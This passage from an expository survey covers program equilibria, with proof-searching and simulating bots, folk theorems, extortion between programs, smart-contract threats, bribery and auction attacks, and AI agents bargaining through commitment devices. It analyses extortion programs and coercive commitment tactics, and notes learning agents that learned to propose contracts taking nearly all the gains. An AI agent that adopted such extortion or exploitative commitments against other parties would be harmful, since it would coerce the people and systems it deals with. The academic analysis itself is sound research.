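4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, and a program that searches for proofs without a limit might never stop. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version in 2019. Under his version, if the proof system can show, for every large k, that the statement is true if it has a proof of at most k characters, then such a proof exists for every k above some threshold.

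Checking every possible proof in turn would still take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two copies of DUPOC could finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the known proof first. It is less clear how well a shortcut like this would work for programs that different people wrote differently.

The argument also works when a program can't be certain that its opponent will cooperate. In a probabilistic version, each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent when q is 95 per cent.

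### Programs that surprise their designers

CUPOD reverses DUPOC's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. For large k, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC because it never defects against a program that cooperates. A proof that both copies will defect would cause both to defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists as well.

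With k = 10, the same two programs would cooperate, because ten characters are too few for any such proof. So letting CUPOD analyse its opponent more thoroughly can turn cooperation into defection. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to become more like DUPOC before revealing their inner workings. The same advice applies to AI agents that cooperate only because they can't predict each other. Clear code also helps against DUPOC, which defects if its opponent's cooperation is too hard to prove.

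An agent could have a rival's complete source code and still predict its behaviour wrongly, since even specialists can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked as easy, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They answered that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against every program when its limit on proof length is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make "I cooperate" false and the whole statement true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, whatever the opponent is like.

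Critch and colleagues also left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which would give DUPOC's owner 5 and CUPOD's owner 0. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, but this symmetry doesn't prove that they take opposite actions. The proof system might not treat the two words alike, in which case one program's search could succeed while the other's failed.

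Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of ordinary arithmetic, a symbol for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two searches must both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. So both searches fail, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every k, but only in proof systems with the same symmetry.

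The results were verified with Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but a proof that passes Lean's check is valid whoever wrote it. Twelve programs make 78 possible pairings, counting each program against itself, and the checked proofs settle 69 of them. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic. Sometimes a program cooperates only because its search for a proof has failed, so an opponent can prove that it cooperates only by proving that the search fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof can be about as short as the ones the search covered.

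### Simulating the opponent

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find in practice, but anyone with a copy of the network can run it. A program that simply ran its opponent would get stuck if the opponent did the same, since each simulation would start another. Oesterheld proposed a way out in 2019, the *ε-grounded Fair Bot*, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε:

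```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent(FairBot) and copy its action
```

When two Fair Bots meet, A's program may simulate B's, which may simulate A's, and so on. Each program has a probability ε of cooperating without starting another simulation, which ends the chain. With ε at 10 per cent, the chain averages nine simulations and exceeds 50 in only about one game in 200. The last program cooperates and every program above it copies that action, so both players get 3.

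Suppose B instead submits a program that always defects. Fair Bot cooperates with probability ε, which gives B 5, and otherwise copies the defection, which gives B 1. B's expected payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 4ε. If ε is at most one half, this is no better than the 3 that B could have had.

A program that defects only some of the time can do better. If B's program defects with probability d, Fair Bot defects with probability (1 − ε)d, assuming that the simulation draws fresh random numbers. B then expects

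3 + (3ε − 1)d − (1 − ε)d².

If ε is one half, B could get 3.125 by defecting half the time. If ε is at most one third, B can't get more than 3 however often it defects, so two Fair Bots form a program equilibrium. The limit depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld uses a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, which allows ε to be as high as two thirds.

### Which programs work together

CliqueBot defects against both DUPOC and Fair Bot, and both defect against it, except when Fair Bot occasionally cooperates unconditionally. But DUPOC and Fair Bot cooperate with each other. If DUPOC could prove that Fair Bot will cooperate, DUPOC would cooperate, and so would Fair Bot, because it either copies DUPOC or cooperates anyway. Such a proof would therefore guarantee its own conclusion, so Löb's theorem applies again.

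Oesterheld extends this result to two other programs that rely on proofs. One cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The other, PrudentBot, defects against programs that cooperate with everyone, because it also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Fair Bot defects against such a program only with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot must not require a higher probability. With this adjustment, all four programs cooperate with one another. Designers who want to cooperate therefore don't all have to choose the same method, which makes an accidental failure less likely than with CliqueBot.

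### What simulation cannot achieve

Fair Bot may never finish running when there are three or more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider what happens if each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε. With ε at 10 per cent, a program starts 1.8 simulations on average, those start 3.24 more, and the number keeps growing. The chance that the process ever ends is at most one in nine.

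One solution is for each program to decide in advance how many layers of simulation to run. It then controls the random numbers given to the programs it simulates, so that each of them runs fewer layers. If all the programs share a source of random numbers, they can support any outcome that gives each player more than the others could force it down to.

Programs that simulate each other can't achieve as much without shared random numbers. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14 and leaves them with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. CliqueBots could support full cooperation in this game, but programs that only simulate each other cannot.

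A program can detect a defection only if it simulates more layers than the defector does. Pirate 1 can exploit this by defecting only when her random numbers call for many layers. Suppose she defects whenever she simulates N or more layers, where N is the largest number she reaches at least three quarters of the time. To deter her, pirate 2 must simulate at least N + 1 layers at least three quarters of the time. But then pirate 2 could defect at that depth himself, and to deter him pirate 1 would have to simulate at least N + 2 layers at least three quarters of the time, which contradicts the definition of N.

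### When programs see only part of each other

An agent may know only roughly what kind of program it faces. Duclaux and colleagues model this *partial transparency* by giving each program a probability for each program its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. A program cooperates if the probability that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with reaches a threshold, which they call its caution. They measure transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes.

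The first test used eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, at full transparency. In each of 1,000 simulated populations, the programs started in a random mixture, and those that earned more became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every population ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in all of them, usually alongside programs that are easier to exploit.

They then reduced transparency. The table shows the lowest level of transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, with separate results for information about how the opponent behaves and information about how its code is written.

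| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these levels, but none did below them, and nearly all of those ended in mutual defection. For example, with a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, raising transparency from 0.47 to 0.48 moved populations from no cooperation to full cooperation.

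The sharpness of these thresholds is probably weak evidence about real agents, because it comes from eight simple programs and an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes the proofs leave undecided. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Partial transparency also removes DUPOC's protection against exploitation, because DUPOC may mistake a defector for another program and cooperate with it.

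More generally, suppose each player could always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes a different action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are then the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, however much else the players learn about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Trial runs of a copied network have the same weakness if the network can recognise a trial.

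## Threats that hold up an equilibrium between programs

Programs that can read each other's full code can sustain many outcomes besides cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, including some that depend on a threat. Which outcomes are possible depends on how badly each player can hurt the other. A player's *punishment value* is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it plays its best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the last section, this value is 1, because the worst an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too.

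Tennenholtz (*Program Equilibrium*, 2004) proved that any payoffs the players could reach in the original game are also the payoffs of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least its punishment value. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*, after a similar one about repeated games that was widely known before anyone published it. In a repeated game, players punish a deviation in later rounds. Programs can punish it in a one-round game because they can detect it in the other program's code before they act.

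Some of these outcomes are very lopsided. In an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs from the last section, the first player expects 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player would like to cooperate less, but if it changed its program, the second would always defect and the first would get at most 1.

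### How the construction works

Each program in Tennenholtz's proof follows the same steps:

1. Compare the other player's program with the agreed one.
2. If they match, play this player's part in the agreed outcome.
3. If they don't, play whatever holds the other player to its punishment value.

Two programs can't each contain the other's full text, because neither text would ever end. Tennenholtz avoided this by having every player submit the same text, which lists everyone's part. Each copy carries out the part listed for the player that submitted it. A player that submits anything else gets at most its punishment value, which is no better than the agreed outcome.

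The punishment may greatly reduce the payoff of the player who inflicts it, but this doesn't make it less credible. In Schelling's small game, Row's threat failed because Row would still have a choice after Column had picked I. Here the owner has no choice left once the programs start to run, and the program doesn't take the owner's loss into account unless someone has written that into it. An equilibrium requires only that neither owner would gain by submitting a different program. When both submit the agreed text, the punishment never happens, so including it doesn't reduce their payoffs. The theorem in effect assumes that the revocation cost is unlimited, but doesn't show how a real agent could arrange that.

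Tennenholtz's players randomise independently, so they cannot reach some outcomes. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives an example in which two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two that both enter earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Each firm would expect 5 if a coin toss decided which of them enters, but at most about 2.8 if they randomise independently and expect equal payoffs. The paper proves a folk theorem for two players whose equilibria include the coin toss. Each player's commitment contains a random number, and the two numbers together determine the result, so neither player can rig it alone.

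### An equilibrium based on extortion

By the same theorem, extortion can be an equilibrium. Suppose a threatener can attack or refrain, and a target can pay or refuse. The table gives the threatener's payoff first.

| | Target refuses | Target pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener refrains** | 0, 0 | 4, −4 |
| **Threatener attacks** | −1, −10 | 3, −14 |

A payment moves 4 from the target to the threatener. An attack lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 and the target's by 10. Whatever the other side does, the threatener does better by not attacking and the target does better by not paying. Without programs, the only equilibrium is therefore no attack and no payment, which gives both sides 0.

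The target can hurt the threatener most by refusing, and the threatener's best reply is to refrain, so its punishment value is 0. The threatener can hurt the target most by attacking. The target's best reply is to refuse, which gives it a punishment value of −10. An outcome of 4, −4 is above both values, and these programs sustain it:

```
Extort(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is PayUp:
        refrain
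    otherwise:
        attack

PayUp(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is Extort:
        pay
    otherwise:
        refuse
```

Tennenholtz's method would combine Extort and PayUp into one text with a part for each player. If the target's owner replaces PayUp, the threatener attacks and the target gets at most −10. If the threatener's owner replaces Extort, the target refuses and the threatener gets at most 0. Neither owner gains by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

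The target can't escape the threat by declining to take part. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* allows each player to make no commitment and play the original game. The other player can't react to the action that player then chooses, but can react to the lack of a commitment, so a threatener can attack any target that opts out.

Even some wasteful outcomes are stable. Suppose the target always pays and the threatener still attacks half the time, giving the threatener an expected payoff of 3.5 and the target −9. The threatener would prefer to skip the attacks, but the target's program could refuse to pay if the threatener's program departed from the agreed text. This pair of programs meets the conditions of the theorem, though it is hard to see why anyone would design it. Penalizing programs for computing time doesn't seem to narrow the range of equilibria much. *Program Equilibria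 and Discounted Computation Time* lowers payoffs in this way and proves an even more general folk theorem.

The peaceful outcome is also still an equilibrium, because both programs can ignore what they read. The target's program then always refuses (AlwaysRefuse), and the threatener's always refrains (AlwaysRefrain).

Suppose one owner submits Extort and the other submits AlwaysRefuse. Extort finds that the target's code is not PayUp and attacks, and the payoffs are −1, −10. Each program is part of an equilibrium, but not the same one. The folk theorem identifies which pairs of programs are stable, but it can't be used to predict which pair the players will submit.

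### What might select an equilibrium

If one owner could read the other's program before choosing, the order of moves would decide the outcome. A target's owner who reads Extort does best to submit PayUp and lose 4 instead of 10. A threatener's owner who reads AlwaysRefuse does best not to make the threat. In both cases, the owner who reads the other's program does worse than if the roles were reversed.

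Oesterheld compares this one-way transparency to the Stackelberg model in economics, in which one player moves first and the other responds. This transparency can also help both sides. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first owner could submit a program that runs the second owner's program and copies its action, which would make cooperation that owner's best choice.

What each side knows when it submits its program matters here, rather than which side submits first. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, an online essay, makes this point about games in general. A threatener that submits Extort on Monday gains no advantage over a target that submits AlwaysRefuse on Tuesday without having seen Extort. The programs will read each other when they run, but by then neither owner can respond.

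Schelling also suggested that people who can't communicate may match their choices by settling on an option that stands out, such as an even split or a round number. He called this a *focal point*. In the extortion game, 0, 0 might stand out because it is what would happen without programs. But where ransoms are routine, paying the usual amount might stand out more. If both owners expected the same outcome, neither would gain by departing from it, but each would like a different outcome to stand out.

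Programs that reason about each other have the same difficulty, because more than one prediction may be self-fulfilling. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* proposes a proof-searching module that receives a list of acceptable outputs, with the best first, so that it looks for the preferred one. This works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the extortion game, the threatener's list would start with payment and the target's with refusal, so the lists would not determine the outcome.

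### Small errors

A misreading can't upset AlwaysRefuse and AlwaysRefrain, because they don't read anything. Extort and PayUp have to recognise each other, and like two copies of CliqueBot they can fail to do so because of a stray space. Here that would lead to an attack. If the two programs fail to recognise each other with probability e, then

- the threatener expects 4(1 − e) − e = 4 − 5e
- the target expects −4(1 − e) − 10e = −4 − 6e

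With e at 10 per cent, these are 3.5 and −4.6. The threatener does better with Extort than by refraining unless recognition fails more than 80 per cent of the time. So fragility alone might not deter a threatener, especially as most of the harm falls on the target.

A milder punishment would make errors less harmful. If Extort attacked only half the time when the target refused, the target would expect to lose 5 by refusing, which is still worse than paying 4. Any chance of attack above 40 per cent would make paying the better choice. But the field has no agreed standard for how robust a program should be. Oesterheld says robustness remains an intuitive idea, and that it is unclear even how severely a program should punish an opponent that defects 5 per cent more often than agreed.

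An owner might also submit the wrong program, and even rare mistakes could undermine the peaceful equilibrium. Suppose nearly all threateners use AlwaysRefrain, but one in a hundred uses Extort by mistake. A target's expected payoff is −0.1 with AlwaysRefuse and −0.04 with PayUp, because PayUp pays only Extort. So targets have a small incentive to switch to PayUp. Once more than one target in five has switched, threateners do better with Extort than with AlwaysRefrain.

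Something like this might happen in a population in which owners copy whatever has worked for others. At full transparency, the Prisoner's Dilemma populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated all reached full cooperation, as did 97.5 per cent of those with a larger set of ten programs. They did so even though the game also has equilibria with no cooperation and one in which both players cooperate 11 times out of 18. We can infer little from these results about whether extortion would spread. Programs that cooperate with each other can spread at no one's expense, because both players do better than they would under mutual defection, whereas the threatener's 4 comes from the target.

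### Stubborn programs and programs that adapt

The effect of rare mistakes depends on which programs are in use. A threatener could submit a program that extorts most targets but refrains if it reads AlwaysRefuse, since attacking that target achieves nothing. This program gets 0 against AlwaysRefuse, whereas Extort gets −1. If both collect 4 from targets that pay, the adaptive program looks better for the threatener.

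But it also gives targets a reason to refuse every threat, as the updateless agent did. If every threatener extorts targets that would pay, a target here does better by always refusing as long as fewer than 40 per cent of threateners attack anyway. If most threateners adapt, targets that always refuse do well and the threateners collect less.

A threatener gains in the same way from targets that adapt. If the target's program pays whenever it would otherwise be attacked, Extort gets 4. The table shows the outcomes when each owner chooses either a stubborn program or one that adapts to a stubborn opponent.

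| | Target always refuses | Target adapts |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener attacks every refuser** | −1, −10 | 4, −4 |
| **Threatener adapts** | 0, 0 | depends on the programs |

Each side wants to be stubborn if the other will adapt, but both do badly if neither adapts. The players face the same problem as in Chicken, this time when they choose their programs.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how two people's reasoning could lead them into conflict. Each owns an AI assistant that will choose one of three time slots for a meeting, and they meet only if the assistants choose the same slot. Owner 1 gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and owner 2 gets the reverse. Both get 1 from slot 3 and 0 if they don't meet.

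Owner 1 thinks that owner 2 may submit an adaptive program, which chooses slot 2 unless the other program is "always slot 1", in which case it chooses slot 1. Against this program, owner 1 can get 3 by submitting "always slot 1". But if owner 2 has submitted "always slot 2" instead, both get nothing. Owner 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 by accepting slot 2. If r is the probability that owner 2's program is adaptive, submitting "always slot 1" has an expected payoff of 3r, so it is the better choice when r is above 1/3.

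If owner 2 reasons the same way, both submit stubborn programs and the meeting doesn't happen. Each owner was wrong about what the other would submit, though neither miscalculated and each program could read the other perfectly. Two adaptive programs of this kind would also fail to meet, because each gives way only to a stubborn program and otherwise insists on its owner's favourite slot.

### Would transparent agents need to carry out threats?

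There is a serious argument that agents that can read each other would rarely have to carry out their threats. In a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation treats carrying out a threat as wasteful, since it harms the target and usually leaves the threatener worse off too. The agenda also draws on political scientist James Fearon's explanations for why rational states go to war, and finds two most plausible: states can't make credible commitments, and they have private information that they may gain by misrepresenting.

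Readable code that nobody can change would largely remove both causes. A target that reads Extort can predict that refusing will lead to an attack, and a threatener that reads AlwaysRefuse can predict that attacking will not bring payment. When Extort meets PayUp, the target pays and the attack never happens. The agenda does not draw this conclusion. It treats as an open question when transparency would make dangerous commitments less likely and when it would make them more likely, since a commitment is more worth making if others can see it.

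A world with few attacks could still have a lot of extortion. The target loses 4 every time it meets Extort, even though Extort never carries out its threat. If anything, a threatener that never has to attack can threaten more targets.

The main objection is that the two owners may choose their programs separately, so the programs may not match. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that earlier work on program games focused on equilibria rather than on failures to coordinate on one. The argument for few attacks is convincing if one owner can read the other's program before choosing, or if the owners have some other reason to expect the same equilibrium. It is much weaker if they have neither, because Extort then detects AlwaysRefuse only when it runs, and it is programmed to attack in that case.

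Oesterheld points out that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player could propose a program text in advance and ask the other to submit the same one. Both want the programs to match, so the other player has good reason to accept. In the extortion game, the threatener would be asking the target to submit a program that pays. If the target thinks the threatener has not yet submitted anything, it may do better to answer that it has already chosen AlwaysRefuse, and to prove it. The threatener therefore needs a target that either believes the threat is already fixed or was going to pay anyway.

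Programs written separately can also misjudge each other when all the code is open. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, in about 2014, where many entries searched for particular words in the opponent's code. The winner, as he remembers it, contained the right words and defected anyway. Those programs were crude, and better analysis would have exposed the trick, but it would not prevent the clash between Extort and AlwaysRefuse, because each program already does what a reader of its code would expect.

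## Smart contracts and cryptographic escrow as commitment devices

In a program game, nobody can change a program after a player submits it. Smart contracts come closer to this than most software does. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers store and update by the same rules. The program can hold money, and its code determines who gets it.

A bargainer binds itself with a contract as follows:

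1. It writes rules for what will happen to the money under each condition.
2. It publishes the contract on the blockchain, where anyone can read the code.
3. It sends money to the contract, and can then get it back only as the code allows.
4. When someone calls the contract, the network's computers run the code and release, return or destroy the money. Each computer repeats the calculation, so the bargainer can't change the result by tampering with its own copy.

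*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitment devices that one agent can use alone from those that need other parties' consent. Smart contracts can be either. An escrow needs both sides to pay in, but an agent making a threat can lock up its own money without anyone else's consent.

### Locks, deadlines and deposits

Many contracts rely on a hash function, which turns any file or number into a short fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the original from it. A *hash-locked* payment goes to whoever supplies the secret that matches a published fingerprint. A *time-locked* payment can't move until a set time. Together they let two strangers trade coins on different blockchains:

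1. Alice chooses a secret, publishes its fingerprint and locks up her coins. Bob can claim them with the secret, but after 48 hours Alice can take them back.
2. Bob locks up his coins on the other blockchain under the same fingerprint. Alice can claim them with the secret, but after 24 hours Bob can take them back.
3. Alice claims Bob's coins, which makes the secret public.
4. Bob uses the secret to claim Alice's coins.

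Bob's coins have the shorter deadline so that Alice can't claim them at the last moment and leave him no time to respond. Alice still has an advantage because she can withhold the secret if prices move against her in the first 24 hours.

A deposit can also bind someone to a rule. Ethereum, a blockchain built for smart contracts, relies on *validators*, who propose and vote on new blocks of transactions. Each must deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks for the same position, the network destroys part of that validator's deposit, and a larger part if many validators do this at about the same time. This penalty is easy to automate because the two signatures prove the offence.

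### A threat backed by a deposit

Suppose A and B run a service through a contract that either of them can cancel. Cancelling would lose A 5 and B 10. A wants B to pay it 4, but B knows that A wouldn't cancel just because B refused. So A puts 6 into a new contract with these rules:

- If B pays A 4 by noon on Friday, A gets the deposit back.
- If B hasn't paid and A cancels the service by midnight on Friday, A gets the deposit back.
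- Otherwise, the contract destroys the deposit.

If B refuses, A loses 5 by cancelling and 6 by backing down, so it cancels. B is therefore better off paying 4 than losing 10. Once B pays, A recovers its deposit and can use it for another threat. With a deposit of only 4, A would back down, because that would cost it less than cancelling.

The contract has to destroy A's deposit if A backs down. If it paid the deposit into another account, that account might secretly belong to A. If it paid B, B could offer to return some of the money to get A to back down.

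B can respond by refusing and publishing a contract that pays A 1.5 if the service is still running on Saturday. A would then lose only 4.5 by backing down, so it backs down and B pays 1.5 instead of 4. To prevent this, A needs a deposit of at least 9, the sum of its execution cost and the payment it wants.

One deposit can't safely back several threats. If A makes the same threat to two partners with a single deposit of 6, and both refuse, carrying out both threats would lose A 10, so A would rather give up the deposit. If carrying out a threat would mean losing a million, the threatener must keep more than a million locked up for as long as the threat stands.

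### Contracts that depend on other contracts

A contract can also control the threatened action itself, so that its maker cannot back down at any price. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) represents deploying such a contract as cutting some of the player's own branches from a game tree, a diagram whose branches are the possible moves. In one example, the first player keeps a coin or hands it over, and the second player then chooses whether to trigger nuclear annihilation. Without contracts, the first player keeps the coin. If the second player has already deployed a contract that removes the option of sparing a player who keeps it, the first player hands it over.

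When both players can deploy contracts, the first contract can depend on the second. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, call a commitment *absolute* if it is irrevocable and can respond to other players' commitments. Such a contract only needs to check whether the other player has deployed exactly the contract it requires, without analyzing what that contract's code does, much as CliqueBot checks for an exact copy of itself.

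Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage, since a player can deploy an empty contract. Their model assumes that everyone knows the order and that later players can read the earlier contracts. Calculating the best contract may also be impractical. A fairly fast method exists for two contracts when players see every move, but with an unlimited number of contracts, the problem belongs to a class for which most computer scientists expect no efficient method.

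Contracts can also disrupt an arrangement that works well without them. Landis and Schwartzbach analyse an escrow for digital files in which the seller publishes a file's fingerprint and deposits 4. The buyer, who values the file at 20, deposits the price of 10 plus another 4. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the file with the fingerprint, and whoever was dishonest loses 4. Normally both are honest and the buyer gains 10.

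But the seller can first commit to sending a wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing a correct one. If the buyer complies, he loses his deposit of 4 but still comes out 6 ahead. He gains nothing by refusing, so he complies. The seller gains nothing from this either, so the attack assumes he will harm others when he loses nothing by it. A deposit above 10 would prevent the attack in this version, though not in a fuller version where the seller can also submit garbage. A different escrow sends disputes to an outside judge with a known error rate. It resists the attack, partly because the judge might wrongly punish the seller after a false dispute.

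A third party can sometimes defeat a threat. In another of their examples, one player can coerce a second only because a third would later make a choice that hurts the second. If the third player commits before the threatener, it can defeat the threat by promising to choose differently should anyone make it. If the third player commits last, it can't help, because it would then have to carry out a promise that leaves it worse off.

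### What the first to commit can take

In an auction, the bidder who commits first can get an item almost free. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an auction with three buyers and two identical items. The buyers value an item at 40, 60 and 100, and know each other's values. Without contracts, the buyers with values of 60 and 100 each bid just over 40 and win.

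Now suppose buyer 3 deploys a contract first. The contract bids almost nothing if the other two buyers commit to bidding even less, and just over 40 if they don't. If they comply, they enter a lottery for the other item at almost no cost. Buyer 2 expects 30 from the lottery and only 20 from the ordinary auction, so he complies. Buyer 1 also complies because he would otherwise get nothing.

Buyer 1 can do the same by threatening to bid just over 60, although she would lose 20 if she had to carry out the threat.

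| Expected gain | No contracts | Buyer 3 commits first | Buyer 1 commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 (value 40) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Buyer 2 (value 60) | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Buyer 3 (value 100) | 60 | 100 | 50 |
| Seller | 80 | about 0 | about 0 |

When buyer 1 commits first, buyer 3 gets less than he would without contracts, but he complies because he would get 40 if he refused. The combined gain also falls, from 160 to 150 or 120, because the lottery may give an item to someone who values it less.

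The attack works in first-price auctions, second-price auctions, and the mechanism that Ethereum has used since 2021 to sell space in its blocks. Ethereum's users pay a base fee, which the network destroys, and an optional tip to the block's producer. The attack would eliminate most of the tips. It requires that bidders' values aren't too spread out, although the attacker can win over a few bidders with very high values by promising them free items. If values are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works in large auctions where bidders outnumber items by less than 53 per cent.

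Block producers could use a similar tactic on users. Suppose a trader values a currency exchange at 100 if it goes into the next block and at 90 if it goes into the one after. Competition from the second block's producer normally limits the first to charging 10. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, describe a contract that commits the first producer to charging nothing unless all later producers commit to charging 100. The later producers would earn nothing by refusing, so they lose nothing by complying, and a small bribe would give them a reason to comply. The trader then has no cheaper alternative, and the first producer can charge the full 100. Landis and Schwartzbach judged that this attack was not yet feasible, partly because most blockchains support only a limited set of instructions.

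### Bribes that cost nothing

A smart contract often depends on a fact that the ledger doesn't record, such as whether a parcel arrived. Programmers call a service that reports such facts an *oracle*. One design, SchellingCoin, takes its name from Schelling's idea of focal points. Users vote on whether a claim is true, and those who vote with the majority receive a reward. If everyone expects the others to vote honestly, each user can expect to earn the reward by doing the same.

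In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, describes how a briber could take over the vote. Suppose the reward is 10 and the claim is false. The briber uses a contract to commit to paying 11 to each person who votes "true", but only if "false" wins.

| Payoff to one voter | Votes "false" | Votes "true", no bribe | Votes "true", bribe on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "false" | 10 | 0 | 11 |
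| Most others vote "true" | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The bribe makes voting "true" pay more, however the others vote. If everyone follows that incentive, "true" wins and the briber pays nothing. The Ethereum Foundation (2016) describes an ordinary bribe that changes the outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma but costs the briber 6. Buterin's briber, by contrast, pays only if the attack fails. If 400 of 1,000 voters take the offer and the rest stay honest, he owes 4,400.

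Buterin considers two defences. Voters could put down deposits that they lose if they vote with the minority, so the bribe would have to exceed the deposit. Or they could agree that 51 per cent will vote honestly so that the rest can collect the bribe. But each honest voter would gain by switching, so the agreement would probably collapse.

Buterin applies the same reasoning to Bitcoin. In 2015, a miner who added a block to the winning version of the ledger earned 25 bitcoins. An attacker could promise 25.01 to anyone who worked on a fraudulent version, payable only if that version lost. He acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived despite this flaw, and suggested that enough miners may be altruistic to make attackers unsure of success. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) finds that bribing a majority of miners can cost less than an earlier estimate implied,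 because each small miner barely affects whether the attack succeeds and most of the harm falls on others.

### A proposal for AI agents

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) propose that AI agents use blockchains and cryptography to make commitments to each other. Much research on cooperation between AI systems assumes a trusted mediator, but a mediator could take bribes or exploit what the agents reveal. A decentralised device would reduce the need for one. In their example of two cars at a junction, a car could gain 1 unit of payoff by disobeying a signal, so a commitment to destroy more than 1 unit of its own payoff if it disobeys would remove the incentive.

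Most of their paper concerns what could go wrong. The block producers who order commitments can read them first and insert their own transactions before or after them. An agent might also give the device false information. The owner of a car at the junction could alter it to misread the signal in its favour, and the car would then break the agreement while its program appeared to follow the rules. In experiments with learning agents, one agent sometimes learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to commit first, perhaps by blocking each other's messages.

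The proposal calls for research and doesn't test AI agents on a blockchain. Its examples of exploitation come from markets where programs already compete for large sums, so they are a reasonable guide to what agents would face.

### Trusted hardware and the power to forget

*Trusted hardware* offers another way to prove which program is running. The processor runs code in an isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It computes a fingerprint of the code and signs that fingerprint with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. A rival checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it expects. The code can stay off the blockchain and use private data without revealing it.

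Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study agents that can commit to forgetting by proving they have erased information. In one example, a seller meets the same customer on two days, and the most the customer would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seller with a memory charges 0.3 on the first day. If the customer buys, the seller infers that he would pay more and charges 0.6 the next day. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him. The seller earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A seller who can prove he will forget charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5, while the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

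Forgetting can also help a bargainer be stubborn. In Abreu and Gul's model, a player gives in partly because a long wait suggests that the rival will never concede. A buyer who keeps forgetting how long he has waited can't draw this conclusion. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the seller recognizes this and accepts the buyer's price.

Victims of extortion might also use it. A gang has reason to punish a shopkeeper who refuses a demand, because this frightens the next one. If only one shopkeeper forgets the gang's past violence, he gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. But if all the shopkeepers forget together and the gang sees this, punishing refusals no longer builds a reputation, so in the new equilibrium the shopkeepers offer little and the gang accepts.

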